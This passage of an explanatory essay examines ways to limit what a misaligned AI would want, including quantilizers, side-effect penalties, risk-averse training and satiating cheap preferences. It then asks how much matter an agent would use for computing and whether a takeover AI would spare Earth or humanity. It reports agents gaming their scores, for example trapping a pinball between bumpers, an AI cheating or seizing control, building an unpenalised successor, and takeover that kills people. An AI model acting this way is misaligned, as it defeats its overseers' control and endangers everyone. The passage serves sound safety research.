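expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution)/q

So if a careful person causes $10 of unforeseen damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most $1,000 on average. If there is a 1 in 10^15 chance that the person would try to convert the Earth, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10^13. A maximiser with the same scores might be certain to convert it. The quantilizer's limit depends only on how unlikely the person is to try this, so it holds without any information about why converting the Earth is bad.

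The guarantee greatly reduces performance. Nobody proved the Riemann hypothesis in the 167 years before Claude and Alpöge did, so the best 1% of human attempts were all failures. A quantilizer that imitated mathematicians with q = 0.01 would almost certainly have produced another failure. If one attempt in a billion would have worked, q would need to be about a billionth, and the unforeseen harm could then be a billion times what it is for people.

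Repetition is another weakness. An agent that chooses anew each day with q = 0.1 can make each day's action up to ten times as likely as it would be for a person. Over ten days, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely. If a disaster requires ten steps in a row, the limit on each step gives little protection. The designer can instead apply the rule once, to a ten-day plan, but that requires a base distribution over whole plans.

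Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also depends on a cap on how much *good* the score leaves out. Without a cap, people's actions can look harmless on average because a few large benefits that the score omits offset large harms that it also omits. The quantilizer might then favor the harmful actions, so only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

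Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks where the score didn't quite measure what the designer wanted. Ordinary maximising agents exploited the score in all three. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted in every task, but they didn't always beat agents that imitated people. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at making a simulated figure hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

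No one has worked out how to train a large AI system to behave this way, according to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

### Making a mess expensive

A more direct approach is to make the agent care about its side effects by subtracting a penalty from its utility. Yudkowsky's 2001 suggestion that an AI should check how many grams of matter an action affects can be turned into a penalty of this kind:

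utility = 1 for success − λ × kilograms of matter disturbed

Even a tiny λ can deter an agent that has nearly finished from converting the whole Earth. If λ is 10^−30, the penalty for converting the Earth's 6 × 10^24 kilograms is 6 × 10^−6. Removing a one-in-a-billion doubt is worth at most 10^−9, so the penalty is at least 6,000 times larger than the benefit. The agent might still use up to 10^21 kilograms, about the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. With λ = 10^−15, it would never use more than a thousand tonnes.

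An agent that is far from success needs a bigger penalty. If it has a 5% chance of finding a proof with its present computers and would be certain to find one if it converted a planet, conversion is worth 0.95. A λ of 10^−30 won't stop it, but any λ above about 1.6 × 10^−25 will. So a designer doesn't have to know exactly how much a planet is worth to people, provided that λ is large enough to protect the planet and small enough to let the agent do its job.

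The designer does have to know what to measure. Mass is a poor measure of harm, because a few grams of the right virus could kill more people than moving a mountain would. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, which also contains some of the theorems about power, proposes penalising an action for how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of *other* goals, compared with doing nothing. Taking over a planet would make the agent much better able to pursue almost any goal, so it would get a large penalty even if the designer had never mentioned planets. In Turner's tests, the penalty made agents more cautious, both in small grid worlds and in more complex ones based on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton.

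A penalty that compares every outcome with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing can create strange incentives. If an AI cures a patient who would otherwise have died, the patient's survival and everything they go on to do are side effects of the cure. Depending on how the designer writes the penalty, the AI might reduce it by curing the disease and then letting the patient die of something else. It might also build a second AI that has no penalty, if its own penalty doesn't count what the second one can do. The first AI can never be sure how large its effects have been, so it may keep monitoring them forever, unless monitoring also counts as an effect.

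A designer could ask an AI for ten paperclips and tell it to leave the world as it would otherwise have been. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argues that an AI smart enough to understand the first half of that request would also understand the second. That may be true, but an AI can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it.

### Training AI to want less

Since 2025 several researchers have looked for limits that companies could train into the AI systems they already know how to build. Forethought recommends making AIs risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. The proposed utility function for an AI with w dollars' worth of resources is

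u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility can never go above 1, but it gets close quickly, reaching 0.63 at $100 and 0.99995 at $1,000. The AI would therefore rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe. It might still want paperclips or proofs for their own sake. The hope is that training it to make such choices about money would also shape how much it wants of whatever the money is for.

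Suppose the AI is sure of having $1,000 but could try to seize the Earth instead, and would end up with nothing if it failed. Success would raise its utility from 0.99995 to almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of failure is below e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If the AI is sure of having $2,000, the chance of failure must be below about 1 in 490 million. The AI would be easy to bargain with, because it could gain very little from the attempt and lose everything.

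But the function never becomes flat, so the AI would still want to seize the Earth if doing so carried no risk, just as Bostrom's paperclip counter would still want to count. Forethought accepts that the proposal wouldn't hold back an AI that was nearly certain of winning, and hopes that weaker AIs would help us align stronger ones before that point. So risk aversion is most useful when premise 5 is in doubt and somebody might still be able to stop the conversion.

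The function also has no lower limit, which can make small doubts matter much more. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an agent might want a lot of computing power to look for remote dangers. Thornley and MacAskill reply that it would care almost as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing one, and that a modest payment would let it do some of that. They still advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising everyone's welfare, because such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

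There is some evidence that a model can be trained to have preferences like these. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make risk-averse choices between low-stakes gambles, then asked it about gambles with astronomically large stakes. Much, but not all, of its caution carried over.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a risk-averse character instead. They wrote short statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four open models to respond as they would if shown those statements. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two bets, either of which could lose it all of that money. One has an 86% chance of winning $28,000, and the other has a 78% chance of winning $890,000.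 The right answer, according to the target function, is the $28,000 bet.

Averaged over twelve versions of the character, the training worked much better on Google's two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models. When the questions took an unfamiliar form, the best versions on Qwen chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with about half the time for models trained directly on the standard questions. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down good bets that were close to the borderline. All four models also came to prefer rewards that arrive sooner, which the researchers had not intended. An AI with no patience would be less interested in a project as slow as dismantling a planet.

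These are answers to questions about imaginary money. Forethought points out that nobody can safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so any method has to rely on good behaviour carrying over from choices with much lower stakes.

In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, Alex Mallen suggests starting from what an AI already wants. He argues that some unintended wants would take developers very little to satisfy. If an AI has come to care about getting high scores, developers can give it the top score after every task unless they catch it undermining them, with a small bonus for good work. The AI then has little to gain from cheating or taking control.

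A satisfied AI does have something to gain from a takeover if it doubts that the scores will keep coming. Mallen expects it to attempt one only if it is more confident of succeeding than it is that its developers will keep their promise. A superintelligence could well be more confident in its own abilities than in any company's promises, and Redwood Research says the method won't work indefinitely as AIs become more powerful.

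The method could also backfire on an AI with mixed motives. If it is driven nine-tenths by a wish for high scores and one-tenth by a wish for something on the scale of planets, satisfying the first wish would leave the second to determine its behavior. To tell whether this is a danger, developers would need to know what the AI wants. When Mallen asked Claude Opus 4.6 about its cheap preferences, it mostly denied having any. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with another $5 if it did its task well, and Mallen paid.

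## How much of its matter would an agent use for computing?

How much of its matter an agent would turn into computers depends on its goal. An agent with an unlimited goal always has a use for another planet, but it may not want the planet for computers. If its goal is to make paperclips, for example, any metal it puts into processors can't go into paperclips. Premise 3 of the strong claim, that the agent gains more from conversion than it gives up, may therefore fail.

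### Computing, making and keeping

Some goals consist of computing, such as finding as many digits of pi as possible or running simulated minds for their own sake. To an agent with such a goal, nearly all matter is worth most as a computer, so premise 3 is easy to satisfy. The agent would still need power supplies, radiators, probes and defences, so a planet it converted wouldn't be entirely computronium. Premise 4, that nothing in the agent's goals weighs heavily enough against conversion to prevent it, also holds if the agent cares only about the computing.

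Most jobs people would give an AI use computing only as a tool for making or doing something else. An agent that wants only paperclips has no objection to destroying planets, so premise 4 holds for it too. Premise 3 is much less certain, because a planet might be worth more to the agent as paperclips than as processors.

Other goals are about keeping something, such as a forest, as it is. Converting the forest would defeat the goal, so premise 4 fails for the forest and whatever it needs to survive, but it needn't fail for anything else. An agent that cared only about one forest could turn Mars into computers that predict fires and tree diseases, much as Bostrom's agent that cares only about its home planet has a reason to convert everything beyond it. An agent that wanted to keep the whole solar system as it found it would have to build its computers elsewhere.

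### A paperclip maker's budget

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how an agent might divide its matter between computers and paperclips. The agent has an amount of matter M. It puts x into computers and uses the rest for paperclips. The computers help it plan, so the number of paperclips it gets from each tonne grows in proportion to x^a, where a measures how much computing helps:

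output = (M − x) × x^a

Moving a little more matter into computers loses x^a paperclips for each unit moved, and gains a(M − x)x^(a−1). At the best division the two are equal, which gives x = a(M − x), or

best share for computers = x/M = a/(1 + a)

| Value of a | Extra paperclips per tonne from doubling the computers | Best share for computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 9% |
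| 0.5 | 41% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 700% | 75% |

With a = 0.1, an agent that put half its matter into computers would make about 35% fewer paperclips than it could with the best split. If it put in only 1%, it would make about 13% fewer. If it turned all its matter into computronium, it would make no paperclips.

A small share of an agent's matter can still be a large amount. The best share in this model doesn't depend on M, so an agent with a = 0.1 would use 9% of its matter for computing whether it had a box of wire or a galaxy. The Sun's planets together have about 447 times the Earth's mass, and 9% of that is about 40 Earths. This agent would make the strong claim true, even though it used most of its matter for something else.

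But the model can't hold for paperclips at every scale, because it assumes that more computing always improves production. At some point the agent will have the best possible factory, and no amount of planning will get a billion ordinary paperclips out of a tonne of steel.

Suppose that more computers stop helping an agent once it has 10^20 kilograms of them, about a tenth of the mass of Ceres. An agent with an Earth's mass of matter would then use one part in 60,000 of it for computing, and an agent with a Sun's mass would use one part in 20 billion. The share falls towards zero as the agent's total matter grows.

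The benefit might instead level off gradually. If an agent uses x of its M tonnes of matter for computing, and the output per tonne of the rest is proportional to x/(x + c), where c is the amount of computing matter that gives half the greatest possible benefit, the best value of x is √(c² + cM) − c. As M grows, the share used for computing shrinks, but the amount still increases. An agent with 100c tonnes would use 9% of its matter for computing. One with a million times c would use only 0.1%, but would have about 110 times as many computers.

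An agent like this may still dismantle planets, only not into computronium. For anyone living on one of them, the difference is unimportant.

The model may also understate how much matter the agent would use for computing. First, only about a third of the Earth's mass is iron, and unless the agent can turn one element into another, it can't make steel out of oxygen and magnesium. If it has no better use for what is left over, it gives up very little by building computers from it. Second, the agent can use the same matter twice. It could turn the planet into computers, plan, and then melt them down to make paperclips. If the planning raised its final output by 5% and recycling wasted 1% of the matter, it would still make about 4% more paperclips.

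Human civilisation is a rough guide to how little of its energy a society with many goals may use for computing. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) multiplies a civilisation's total power, the fraction it can spare for computing, and the operations it gets from each joule to estimate how much machine thinking it could support. In 2024 data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 0.24% of the world's primary energy, mostly for ordinary work such as video and payments. Farming, factories and transport take most of the world's energy. Sharma calculates that AI hardware using all of humanity's present energy would match roughly two billion human brains, though the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

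We can't infer a future agent's value of a from this figure, because humanity isn't one agent maximising one thing, and the share is rising quickly. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes a calculation by the astronomer Greg Laughlin and colleagues, which found that if computing kept growing exponentially, in roughly a century it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. One reader asked what anybody would be computing, and compared the projection to a 19th-century economist urging the government to train far more blacksmiths because the trends showed a huge future demand for horseshoes.

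### What would a Sun-sized computer add?

Even an agent whose only goal is computing may gain very little from a bigger machine. The Sun has 333,000 times the mass of the Earth. If computing power grew in proportion to mass, which ignores the practical limits on such large machines, going from an Earth-mass computer to a Sun-mass one would help some tasks far more than others.

| Task | Extra computing it needs | Gain from 333,000 times as much |
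|---|---|---|
| Running simulated minds | Twice as much for twice as many minds | 333,000 times as many minds |
| Estimating an average from random samples | Four times as much to halve the error | An error 577 times smaller |
| Simulating a fluid on a three-dimensional grid | 16 times as much to halve the spacing | A grid 24 times finer |
| Trying every possible string of bits | Twice as much for each added bit | 18 more bits |

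Halving the grid spacing in a fluid simulation takes 16 times as much computation, because the grid has eight times as many cells and the simulation needs twice as many time steps.

If an agent is searching for an unknown string of 0s and 1s and can do no better than try them all, each added bit doubles the work. An Earth-mass computer made of Drexler's molecular rods, at 6 × 10^45 operations a second, could try every string of 176 bits in a year if each try took one operation. Adding the Sun's mass, about 333,000 times Earth's, would extend the search by about 18 bits, or a little over two characters of typed text. An AI checking every possible proof in order of length could use a whole star to reach proofs about two characters longer.

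Using still more matter doesn't help much. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the mass of the observable universe at 6 × 10^52 kilograms, about 10^28 Earths, which would add 93 bits. Extra matter would add the same number of bits if the computers were quantum. A quantum computer can search N possibilities in about √N steps, but if k machines split the list, each still needs about √(N/k) steps. In a fixed time, N can therefore grow only in proportion to k, so the Sun still adds 18 bits.

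An agent that wants only to find the string may still use the Sun for computing. Suppose it has tried every string of up to 176 bits and thinks the answer is equally likely to have any length from 177 to 1,000 bits. Using the Sun would give it about a 2% chance of finding the string. That chance is reason enough if the agent has no better method and no other use for the Sun. An agent with almost any other use for a star would do better to skip the search, and a clever agent would look for a way to avoid trying every string.

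### Better algorithms instead of more matter

A better method can replace a great deal of hardware, as it did in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The falling cost of AI gives some idea of how quickly this can happen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary for the research group Epoch AI, report that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents, a drop they put at 725-fold. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), covers five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds an average fall of 47% a quarter.

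If the price of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year, five years of progress would equal the step from an Earth-sized computer to a Sun-sized one. That comparison exaggerates what algorithms can do, because the price also falls when chips get cheaper or companies compete. One reader pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall may be a subsidy to users. The rate also varies with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye find that the fall also slows, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

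In the paperclip model, better algorithms can raise, lower or not change the share of matter an agent should use for computing. If they make every computer k times as effective, the output becomes (M − x) × (kx)^a. The factor k^a multiplies the output equally for every x, so the best share is still a/(1 + a), and the agent makes more paperclips with the same number of computers. If computing stops being useful at some point, the agent reaches that point with 1/k of the matter, and the share falls. If the algorithms instead make additional computing more useful, they raise a, and the agent should build more computers.

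AI provides evidence of this last effect. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed many of the improvements from small models one at a time, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. When they added other researchers' estimates for the improvements they hadn't tested, the total at that scale was still less than a hundredfold.

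Most of the rest seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with older LSTM networks. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the much larger models of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers combined with a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. This is a long extrapolation, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. If it is right, developers with little hardware gained far less from the new algorithms than those with a lot.

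Companies have not responded to cheaper AI by buying fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Anthropic has competitors and a growing number of customers. An AI looking for a single proof would have neither, and once it found an efficient method, it could finish the job and stop. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can never finish, and it needs somewhere to store the digits however good its algorithm is.

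### How far apart can the parts be?

Messages also take longer to cross a larger computer. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter. In that time, one of Drexler's processors, at a billion instructions a second, would carry out 42 million instructions. Across a machine as wide as the Earth's orbit, light takes nearly 17 minutes, enough for a trillion instructions. A reader of Centauri Dreams thought a machine of that size would suit only jobs that one can send off and collect later, such as training an AI.

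For some goals the delay hardly matters. Simulated minds can live in separate places, and processors trying different strings need to report only if they find the right one. Sandberg and colleagues contrast such goals with "serial" ones, in which the whole machine has to be up to date before each step. They consider a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies, which a message would take 326 million years to cross. It could easily produce pleasure locally, but a single train of thought that needed the whole computer would be extremely slow. An agent might therefore do its planning in a small, fast core and use distant matter only for work that splits easily. If it had little work of that kind, extra computers would stop helping, as they did for the paperclip maker.

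Energy limits large machines as well. Erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, means that a colder computer can erase more bits with each joule. The astronomer Jason Wright applied it to Dyson spheres, which are swarms of machines that surround a star and collect its light. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres*, found that for a large sphere

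rate of computing ∝ mass^(1/4)

Once the swarm catches all the starlight, more matter brings in no more energy. It only lets the agent build a wider sphere, which gives off the same heat from a larger surface and so runs cooler. With 16 times the mass, the sphere can be four times as wide and run at half the absolute temperature, which lets it compute twice as fast. Doubling the mass increases computing speed by only about 20%.

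Wright notes that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Adding Jupiter, which has 318 times that mass, would make the shell compute only about four times as fast. Wright finds that each extra gram adds very little computing once the swarm uses about 10% of the starlight. Since gathering mass presumably takes some effort, he expects builders to choose a smaller, warmer swarm.

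This further reduces the share for computers in the paperclip model. If computing grows only as x^(1/4), output per tonne grows as x^(a/4), and the best share becomes a/(4 + a). For a = 1 that is 20% instead of 50%, and for a = 0.1 it is about 2.4% instead of 9%.

The outer shells of Bradbury's Matrioshka brain would run on the waste heat of the inner ones. Wright calculates that at Landauer's limit the inner shells add nothing, because a single outer shell could do their calculations too. If the engines are imperfect, the extra shells reduce the total amount of computation. Nested shells could still be worthwhile for computers that run far above the limit, as all present ones do.

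An agent that gets its power from starlight has a reason to leave the star burning and turn only planets and other loose matter into computers. But Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime. An agent that knew a better way than fusion to turn mass into energy, for example with black holes, might prefer to take the star apart.

### Waiting for a colder universe

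Landauer's limit also suggests that a patient agent should compute later. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvin and gets colder as space expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will reach its lowest temperature, about 3 × 10^−30 kelvin, in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now.

They proposed this as a possible explanation for why we see no aliens. Under their aestivation hypothesis, older civilisations have already spread, secured the matter they want and gone to sleep until computing is worthwhile. (To aestivate is to sleep through the summer, as some animals do.) The wait need not be unpleasant, because a mind that runs on a computer can pause without noticing.

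The full gain of 10^30 would be hard to get. A machine using all the mass of a supercluster at the coldest possible temperature would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to get rid of the heat. Sandberg and colleagues think a more realistic machine would run at about 10^−8 kelvin, which the cosmic background radiation will reach in around 270 billion years. Each joule would then support roughly 300 million times as much computing as it does today.

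An agent would still have a reason to wait if it used reversible computing, which erases nothing in normal operation, because errors build up in any computer and correcting them means erasing bits. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect even the best machines to run out of usable energy eventually.

The hypothesis gives very little reason to think planets would be spared. The agents postpone the computing at most, and they gather matter before they wait, since the expansion of space will carry distant galaxies out of reach and others might take what is left. But an agent with a limited goal could wait instead of gathering more matter. A calculation that would now use up the whole mass-energy of the Earth would, with the full gain from waiting, need only the energy in about 6 milligrams of matter. Sandberg and colleagues note that civilisations with bounded goals might stay at home for this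 reason. That would be risky if more ambitious neighbours were on their way.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson argue that the case for waiting is wrong. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer's memory and into something else. The case for waiting assumes that this disorder has to go into the background radiation, and putting it there takes more energy when the radiation is warmer. But the universe today contains plenty of other places to put it.

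If an agent has a hot body and a cold one, it can run an engine on the heat flowing between them. The engine can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold body until both bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase this way depends on how different the two bodies were at the start, not on the temperature of deep space, so the agent loses nothing by starting now instead of waiting for space to cool.

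Bennett and colleagues conclude that an agent has no reason to wait while it can still gain control of more matter or use such differences within the matter it has. Even after it has exhausted both, it could build a huge container, trap some of the background radiation inside, and later use the difference between the trapped radiation and its other supplies. Any spare matter would do for the walls. The cooling of the universe therefore gives an agent an extra reason to seize matter, including cold, inert matter it would otherwise have no use for.

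They admit that their model simplifies the expanding universe, and say that a more realistic treatment of the radiation might undermine both their reply and the original argument. But even then, the hypothesis would be unlikely to imply that planets would be spared, because both sides expect a computing agent to take the matter early and disagree about when it would use it.

The two papers also differ on how far the reasoning extends. Sandberg and colleagues treat the amount of computing and storage as a good measure of what nearly any agent could achieve. That measure suits an agent that wants knowledge or simulated happiness much better than one that wants steel. Bennett and colleagues apply their point directly to other work. Rearranging a galaxy into a work of art produces friction, which creates disorder that the agent also has to put somewhere, so on their account an agent making art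 or paperclips has no more reason to wait than one doing mathematics.

Some agents might move somewhere colder instead of waiting, since computing is more efficient in contact with something colder. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* argues that heat would remain the main obstacle to efficient computing for advanced civilisations and would dominate their policies.

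### Smaller instead of larger

The futurist John Smart proposes in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", building ever smaller, denser and more efficient machines until they end up in something like a black hole. He suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, harvesting energy and even meeting other civilisations. If he is right, an agent that wanted to think better would shrink its computers rather than spread them across the galaxy.

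The idea has some merit. A Centauri Dreams piece about the philosopher Clément Vidal notes that the speed of light limits smaller machines less. For a goal that requires computing steps in sequence, a dense computer could be much better than a Dyson sphere. Chips have also improved largely by getting smaller.

Smart's claim is much stronger than that. He compares civilisations to embryos, whose development constrains them to pass through the same stages, and calls any civilisation that stays in ordinary space a "developmental failure". Embryos develop reliably because their ancestors reproduced and passed on instructions that worked, and civilisations have no obvious equivalent. Smart answers that the universe may reproduce, with intelligence playing a part, but nobody has shown that it does.

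In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) still maintains that the most complex networks always head inward and that machine life will be more ethical than we are. He concedes that there is little science today to prove or disprove his wider beliefs about this future. A reader objected that culture, not development, makes people more predictable as they grow up. Smart replied that adults settle into routines in every culture. Even if that is true of people, it is weak evidence about superintelligences.

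A rule that covers every civilisation also fails if there is a single exception. Sandberg and colleagues raise this problem for most explanations of why we see no aliens, including their own, and suggest that powerful civilisations might force others to conform. An agent that wanted paperclips would be an exception to Smart's rule, because it couldn't make and keep them inside a black hole.

Making a computer denser shrinks it without reducing the amount of matter it needs. A black hole with the mass of the Earth would have a radius of about nine millimetres, but making it would use up the whole Earth. If an agent's goal is to run as many minds as possible, two dense computers are better than one, so the agent still has the same reason to collect material for the second.

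## Would a misaligned superintelligence spare the Earth?

A superintelligence that had taken over the Solar System would have the Sun and seven other planets to use, so some people expect it to leave the Earth alone. How much it would lose by sparing the Earth depends on which resources it is short of.

| What the agent is short of | The Earth's share |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 4.5 parts in ten billion |
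| Matter of any kind, including the Sun's | 3 parts in a million |
| Matter in planets | 0.2% |
| Matter in the four rocky planets | 51% |

The sunlight figure comes from Yudkowsky (2024), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. It is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, or (R/2d)², where the Earth's radius R is 6.4 × 10^6 metres and its distance from the Sun d is 1.5 × 10^11 metres.

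Rock is much scarcer than light. Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, and any rock they contain lies under thousands of kilometres of hot gas. An agent that wanted metal soon would look first at Mercury, Venus, the Earth and Mars, and the Earth makes up slightly more than half of their combined mass. A paperclip maker that spared the Earth would therefore lose about half its easily available metal. An agent that wanted computing might lose less, because by Wright's rule for large swarms around a star, computing speed grows only as the fourth root of mass. A swarm built from the other three planets would be only about 16% slower than one built from all four.

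The agent would probably start elsewhere, but that would only delay the Earth's destruction. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 80 minutes, while pulling the Earth apart takes about a week's worth.

Sparing the Earth might also delay the agent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the delay would lose it well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach. If the galaxies within its reach move out of range over about ten billion years, a month's delay loses it about one part in 120 billion. But an agent that values each year 10% less than the year before would lose about 0.9% of the value of everything by waiting a month, which is about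 19 million times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

### Living next to a very large computer

An agent could kill everyone on Earth without touching the planet. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that if an AI wrapped the Sun in a Dyson sphere, living things would freeze. If the AI left a hole in the sphere for the Earth's light, it would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, by Yudkowsky's figure.

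Leaving a hole in the swarm for sunlight to reach the Earth might not be enough. The swarm would re-emit nearly all the energy it collects as infrared. If it lay inside the Earth's orbit and gave off heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would get about as much energy from the swarm as it now gets from the Sun. Sunlight through the hole would roughly double that total. Doubling the energy a planet absorbs raises its absolute temperature by about a fifth, which for the Earth means warming of roughly 50°C. To prevent this, the agent would also have to shield the Earth or send its waste heat elsewhere. Neither would be hard for an agent that could build a Dyson sphere, but it would do so only if it wanted to spare the Earth.

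The damage could begin long before that. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher replying to Soares in the comments, thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth are a more plausible and more important danger than a Dyson sphere. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If an AI's industry on Earth started at 20 terawatts, ran on something like fusion and doubled every month, after about 13 months it would be giving off heat as fast as the Earth absorbs energy from the Sun.

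A misaligned AI could spare humanity and still convert the Earth, because keeping people alive takes far fewer resources than keeping the planet as it is. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, as Yudkowsky notes. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might boil the oceans and house everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks the second option could take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources.

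### An agent that doesn't care at all

Soares's post is about an AI with no interest in people. He and Benson-Tilsen used a model to argue that such an AI can take both the Earth and the rest of the Solar System. By their figure of 10^8 joules per square metre, all the living matter on land holds about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 40 microseconds. Soares argues that an AI would use even this tiny amount to start slightly sooner and catch galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach.

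He also thinks an AI would see people as a threat, since anyone who has built one superintelligence might build another, and that taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, answered in the comments that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person. He thinks the computing would take little energy compared with what people's bodies need. If Shulman is right, even a slight reason to keep people alive could be enough for an AI to guard them. An AI with no such reason would still prefer whichever option used fewer resources.

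Yudkowsky makes the same case with an analogy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is $77. He won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. Some readers objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times that amount. Yudkowsky replies that a rich man spends money on what he cares about, and that you can infer very little about his priorities from his wealth. If Arnault gave $77 to causes at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible causes than that.

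I think this is a good reply to anyone who argues only from the size of the Solar System, but it doesn't address the possibility that the AI cares slightly about the people who made it.

### Would a little kindness be enough?

Christiano thinks an AI is unlikely to be totally indifferent to people. He estimates that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would matter more. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and he says people would spend much more than that to protect the environment, help aliens, treat fictional characters well, or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If training gives an AI preferences as messy as ours, one of them might well be to leave its makers alone. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

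Soares accepts that an AI may well care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He expects it to make an improved version of us, much as people trying to preserve nature might also remove the suffering of wild animals. He and Yudkowsky develop this reply in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* lists among its central points that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly.

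*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, argues that a small preference doesn't come with its own small share of resources, and that the AI's other preferences also affect how it treats people. If it devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or hold everyone to the moral views of the 2020s forever. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

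The agent in the Bit Universe did something similar when it erased the 0s that people wanted to keep. An AI that wants happy people to exist could likewise decide that the existing people are a poor use of the space they take up.

But an AI could care about people in other ways. One of Soares's readers suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. It wouldn't create humans or octopus people if there were none, but it would avoid trampling on any it found. Such an AI would only be holding back, so it would have no ideal human to build in place of existing people. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up many stray preferences from its training text. Even if it picked up a wish for people to be free, they mostly don't expect that wish to last once the AI began to examine and rewrite itself. Neither side has shown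 which kind of caring, if any, a superintelligence would end up with.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient, or in a race with other AIs. It might also neglect to keep people alive, just as human organisations are bad at small tasks that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work.

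| Possible cause of extinction | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
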